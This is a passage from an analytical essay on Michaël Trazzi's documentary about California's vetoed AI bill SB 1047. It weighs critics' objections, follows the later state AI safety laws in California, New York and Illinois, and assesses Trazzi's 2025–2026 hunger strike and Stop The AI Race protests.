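Trazzi calls it "extremely unusual" for politicians in Washington to comment against the bill. The politicians partly agreed. Lofgren told Wiener that she "rarely" contacted the state legislature about its bills, and the eight House members called their own letter "somewhat unusual". *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill*, by the law firm Covington & Burling, described the appeals as rare and named a Republican, Jay Obernolte, among those who made them.

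Trazzi's claim that it was unusual for members of Congress to comment on California politics at all is too broad. The Los Angeles Times' *Congressional representatives urge Brown to sign immigration bill* (2013) reported that 28 California Democrats in the House had asked Governor Jerry Brown to sign the Trust Act, which would have made it harder to deport immigrants. Pelosi and Lofgren were among them. Members had made a similar appeal the year before, but Brown vetoed that version of the bill.

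In the immigration case, though, House Democrats supported a fellow Democrat's bill, whereas in 2024 they asked a Democratic governor to veto one. The precedent therefore does not refute Trazzi's narrower point. He adds that Pelosi had never before opposed members of her own party in this way, let alone one from her own district. No evidence has surfaced for or against this claim, and establishing it would require searching decades of her statements.

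### The objections Trazzi took seriously

After describing the conflicts of interest, Trazzi wrote that many people had genuine concerns. He gave only a line each to the founders he had met at the veto party and to four people whose arguments he considered valid but had left out of his film to focus on the story of the bill.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that work on open-source software or AI, shared the founders' worry about open-source AI. They told Wiener on 8 August that the bill needed significant changes to avoid harming the open-source community. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, said in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* that a developer could test a model properly and still be liable after someone else modified it. He compared this to saying that nobody should produce raw materials that might end up in something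 dangerous. Lofgren had argued that startups can use advanced models only because bigger companies give them away, and that the bill would lead those companies to stop.

According to the Carnegie Endowment's (2024) summary, Wiener answered by citing the "controlled by" wording and the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. Gandhi added that the bill would create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for open-source developers and academics. These provisions would have protected most founders from direct liability, but the founders' real problem was that Meta would still have had a reason to hold back its next model. The better reply is that the bill covered only the very largest models, so founders could have kept using all the smaller ones.

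Leonard Tang, co-founder of the AI testing company Haize Labs, wanted to regulate downstream applications, meaning the products that companies build on top of a model. This approach lets the rules fit the use, because a hospital's diagnostic tool needs different tests from a bank's lending system, even if the same model runs both. Industry groups made a related argument in a coalition letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association. They said the bill's basic flaw was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

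Astral Codex Ten gives the sharpest answer, which is that if al-Qaeda fine-tunes a Llama model for terrorism, al-Qaeda is the maker of the application and is unlikely to comply with California's regulations. This is convincing for the harms the bill covered, but it isn't an argument against Tang's approach for hiring, lending or medicine, which the bill didn't address. A legislature could use both approaches, and Ball himself expected that rules for models, particular industries and people's conduct would all be necessary.

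Gabriel Weil wanted the bill to go further, with strict liability and punitive damages. Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, so it has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have demanded under a reasonable care standard.

Punitive damages address a different gap. Suppose that releasing a model carries a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. If the developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt, its expected loss is only $50 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $100 million on a safeguard that would remove the risk. If courts award more than the actual damage for smaller accidents of the same kind, the developer has to take the danger seriously before the catastrophe happens.

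Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, defended the weaker standard in The Cognitive Revolution, stressing that Meta would not have been strictly liable for what others did with its models. Strict liability would have given the founders at the veto party much stronger grounds for their fears, because no amount of testing would have protected a company that published its model from liability. It would also have been harder to pass, given how much Wiener had to soften the actual bill. Weil's argument is economically sound, but it was hardly a reason to prefer no bill, and he supported this one.

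Jeremy Nixon was concerned about fine-tuning, and Trazzi mentions hackathons he held on the subject but doesn't give their results. In August, CCIA (2024), another technology trade association, published a coalition letter pointing out that a third party could train a model on data about chemical or biological weapons that the model's developer had deliberately left out. Ball noted that Meta would be legally responsible for the vast majority of modified Llama models, across an immense number of possible uses. Even Labenz, who wanted Newsom to sign, thought the $10 million threshold was too high and possibly unfair to Meta, since people often fine-tune a model for $5 or $100.

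The coalition went too far when it compared developers to engine designers who would be "automatically liable" for whatever others built, because the standard in the final bill was what a reasonable developer would have done. Supporters also hoped the bill would encourage technical solutions. Dan Hendrycks had recently worked on training models so that users could not easily remove their safeguards. If such methods became reliable, a careful developer would know what to do, and anyone who spent heavily to defeat the protection would be responsible for the result. Ball said this research would be close to a silver bullet if it succeeded, but that it seemed to make the models slightly less capable. The research was still at an early stage in 2024, so Nixon's concern was fair.

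On the same podcast, Ball set out a hypothetical scenario that Trazzi does not describe. Criminals carry out a cyberattack, and investigators learn that they used a particular AI model. The investigators don't have the conversations, so nobody knows how much the model helped. A California prosecutor hoping to become nationally famous sues the developer anyway. A single judge then has to decide what counts as evidence that the model "materially enabled" the attack, and a poor decision becomes the standard for the whole country.

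Calvin replied that the common law already works this way, since a judge's interpretation of reasonable care in one case can have very large, long-lasting effects. He thought the bill would have made such a case more predictable by specifying for courts and companies that reasonable care includes testing and cybersecurity. Ball doubted that existing law went that far. He said that software licences often waive liability and courts have rarely held software makers negligent, whereas SB 1047 would have made the liability certain.

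A licence binds the customer who accepts it, though, and the victims of an attack on a power grid would not have accepted one. Existing liability is therefore broader than Ball suggested, at least for the disasters the bill addressed. His point about evidence is harder to answer, especially for open-weight models, since a criminal who runs a model on his own computer leaves no record with the developer. Ball did not think this was a reason to reject every such law, and he told Calvin that a simplified federal version of SB 1047 could "basically get the job done" for the next few years.

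## The lessons Trazzi drew, and what he did in 2025 and 2026

Trazzi drew few explicit lessons from SB 1047, although he had spent months on it. In May 2025, he wrote that most people started paying attention to the bill between May and September 2024, although its story began in September 2023 with Wiener's intent bill. Later, in his post-mortem of the film, he said he should have spent more time at the start explaining what AI safety is, why AI matters and what AI regulation means, so that people who had never heard of SB 1047 could follow the story and understand why they should care.

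Trazzi made an observation about timing but gave no advice about what anyone should have done with the earlier months. The bill's supporters did build a coalition. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice (now called Encode), told 80,000 Hours about recruiting labour unions and Hollywood actors and coordinating letters of support. The dates give some support to the idea that they should have built a wider coalition before their opponents organised, since the Senate passed the bill almost unanimously in May and the main attacks came between June and August. But both houses of the legislature passed the bill before the governor vetoed it, and it is hard to know whether a larger coalition would have changed his mind.

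Another possible lesson is that supporters should answer false claims before they spread, but the kill-switch dispute is a weak example. Explanations could not have settled it while the bill's own wording supported the critics, so Wiener needed to fix the text sooner. Trazzi did not draw this lesson.

His wish to reach beginners also made the film less accurate. The narration attributes the early bill's widening coverage to "compute getting cheaper". Trazzi acknowledged in a footnote to his May post that better algorithms were the main cause, and that he had simplified the point for a broad audience. A viewer who hears only about cheaper computing doesn't learn why the bill's early performance test mattered so much.

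### Who saw the film

Trazzi had hoped for 100,000 YouTube views within two months. In his post-mortem, he reported about 20,000 on YouTube and 100,000 on X, with 2,500 hours watched. The YouTube count was far below his goal, even if he took it before the two months were up. An earlier short film of his had reached about 40,000 views.

The hours watched are more informative than the number of views. Dividing 2,500 hours by 20,000 views gives 7.5 minutes per view, a quarter of a 30-minute film, which matches the 25 percent retention rate Trazzi reported. The hours therefore almost certainly come from YouTube alone, and they are equivalent to 5,000 complete viewings. The X figure is hard to compare because scrolling past a video can count as a view after a few seconds. Trazzi thought the film would have done better on a streaming service, where people expect to watch documentaries.

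These figures don't show who watched the film. California has 120 legislators and one governor, so a single screening for committee staff could affect policy more than thousands of views by people who already follow AI. Trazzi wrote that he was in talks to show the film at the UK Parliament and wanted to send it to lawmakers in Britain and the United States if he could find the money. There is no known record that the screening took place, or that a legislator or committee cited the film. Wiener gave Trazzi an interview, but he already knew what had happened to his own bill.

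The film came out in May 2025, also too late to inspire the next two state bills. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January, and New York legislators had introduced the RAISE Act in March. The film could have influenced later votes on either bill, but there is no evidence that it did.

### Could a narrow bill pass?

In his October 2024 appeal, Trazzi quoted Samuel Hammond, who thought the veto meant that a bill "narrowly focused on catastrophic risk" would lack political support, even after its author had made it nearly toothless. Trazzi did not say whether he agreed. Hammond's fear was reasonable at the time, but California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on catastrophic risk from AI.

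Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so its subject is no broader than SB 1047's.

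SB 53's duties are much lighter, however. The law doesn't require a developer to hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk or to be able to shut one down, and Revanur said its supporters had to negotiate away the outside audits. TechCrunch's *Why California's new AI safety law succeeded where SB 1047 failed* called this approach "transparency without liability".

SB 53 uses the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 computing operations, to determine which models it covers. Its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company with a dangerous specialised model avoids most of them. Newsom had given that kind of gap as a main reason for vetoing SB 1047, yet he signed SB 53. He may have minded the gap less because the new law required less, or his objection may never have been decisive.

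Something similar happened in New York. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned developers from releasing models with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, about what SB 1047 would have allowed for a model just over its cost threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating to remove the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the same as in SB 1047 and much shorter than California's. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic both supported the final law.

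A more accurate version of Hammond's reading would be that governors will sign a catastrophic-risk law that mostly requires disclosure but resist one that lets the state judge whether a model is safe to release. Two governors are a small sample, but both faced strong industry pressure and reached nearly the same position.

Illinois has already gone further than that pattern suggests. Its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Qureshi (2026), summarising the interview with Revanur, presented these audits as evidence that each state's law makes it easier to pass a stricter one elsewhere. The "kill switch", a requirement that had done SB 1047 great harm, also came up again in New York. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported Hochul as saying that the state could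 require safeguards such as a kill switch, though the RAISE Act does not require one.

As of December 2026, SB 53 has been in force for almost a year. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York opened its registration portal for developers in November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

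The federal government could still block all three laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and some members of Congress have tried to override such laws by statute. a16z helped fund a political committee that sought to defeat Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Legislators considering a similar bill can now point to laws that passed, but they still have reason to expect opposition.

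Revanur argued that SB 1047 had made SB 53 possible because the campaign had introduced legislators to frontier AI regulation, built a coalition and brought the subject to Newsom's attention. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li. The group's report recommended the disclosure rules and whistleblower protections that became the core of SB 53. Li had opposed SB 1047 but helped to prepare its successor, which is some evidence against the suggestion that she was simply serving a16z.

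Revanur's organisation co-sponsored both bills, so she had an interest in describing the first as a useful failure. She also conceded that new reasoning models had since made people in Sacramento more anxious about AI. Still, the expert group is a documented link between the two bills, and the coalition that failed to save SB 1047 in 2024 was ready when Wiener tried again. Her account supports the inference about building support early better than anything Trazzi wrote.

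### The hunger strike and the marches

Trazzi turned to protest. In early September 2025 he began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, a few days after another activist, Guido Reichstadter, started one outside Anthropic in San Francisco. Three marches under the name Stop The AI Race followed in San Francisco in 2026.

| Protest | Addressed to | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger strike, London, September 2025 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | State publicly that DeepMind will halt frontier development if all other major AI companies agree to do so |
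| March, 21 March 2026 | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk | Commit publicly to pausing if every other major lab credibly does the same |
| March, 11 July 2026 | The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Commit to stop developing more powerful models if every other major AI company, including those in China, does the same |
| March, 17 September 2026 | The mayor and Board of Supervisors of San Francisco | Declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city |

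The statement that Remmelt (2025) reproduced in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* also called on DeepMind's managers, directors and employees to do everything they could to stop the race. The concrete request to Hassabis was much smaller, a conditional promise. Such a promise requires nothing of a company while its rivals carry on, so refusing to make one is awkward for an executive who says that AI could be catastrophic.

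The same feature limits what the promise can achieve. If every company promises to stop once the others have stopped, they can all keep their word and go on building, because none of them has to stop first. Someone has to set a date and check that everyone complies. Trazzi seems to regard the promise as a first step. He told Campbell (2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*) that "once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause", it would be possible to enforce one.

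Mikhail Samin, a commenter on LessWrong, had raised this problem during the hunger strike. He thought all the companies were extremely unlikely to agree unless the US government told them to, and asked why Trazzi didn't press the companies to call for government action instead. Samin also thought hunger strikes suited only campaigns that wanted to make their target look like a villain. Trazzi replied that he had not portrayed Hassabis as a villain, and that the request was reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about AI safety. He was confident the strike would prove worthwhile and offered to discuss it again at the end of the year.

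In January 2026, Trazzi offered a short film, *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, as his follow-up to Samin. He pointed to coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News and to support from DeepMind employees. The company did not respond, according to Morgan (2026).

Later that month Hassabis told an audience at Davos that he would be open to a conditional pause, which had been the hunger strike's main request, according to Stop The AI Race's page for the March protest (2026). This was less than the commitment Trazzi had wanted, and there is no evidence that the strike produced it. Trazzi himself defended the request on the grounds that it fitted Hassabis's existing views. If it did, Hassabis might well have said the same thing without any protest.

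Trazzi announced the March protest as a response to Anthropic's revised safety policy, which no longer included a commitment to pause. He expected about 140 people, and Campbell reported dozens outside Anthropic. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi (2026) expected about 200 people from 13 groups at the July march, including many whose main concern was data centres. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) put the crowd in the low hundreds. Sloan said he would not have joined a march against AI in general, but came because this demand was clear and could conceivably be met.

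Sloan also quoted a statement by the Anthropic Institute that came close to meeting it. The institute said it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other frontier developers did the same and systems existed to check that nobody was cheating. Trazzi did not consider "expect" a commitment. He had a point, but the institute had identified the practical obstacle, since a firm promise would be no easier to verify than a vague one.

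The September march was different because Trazzi appealed to the city of San Francisco. He did so because Amodei and Altman had just called for government intervention to control the pace of AI, and the federal government had not yet responded. This brought him closer to Samin's view that governments would have to act. The city was an odd choice, though, because companies can train their models in data centres far outside its limits. The march took place on a Thursday morning, two days after he announced it on the forum, and Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters.

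Trazzi did not necessarily conclude from the veto of SB 1047 that he should give up on legislation and confront the companies directly, but others did reason along those lines. The EA Forum essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recounts advice that a pause was politically unrealistic and that advocates should settle for small improvements, then brings up the fate of SB 1047, a bill with "a fairly light touch".

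Trazzi is not known to have made this connection himself, so it is unproven. His announcements of the hunger strike and the marches don't mention the bill. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, he mentions a documentary on American AI policy as part of his career. The timing doesn't support the connection either, because he began the strike almost a year after the veto, in the same month that California's legislature passed SB 53. He gave Samin a simpler explanation, that he probably would not have been outside DeepMind if Reichstadter had not gone first.
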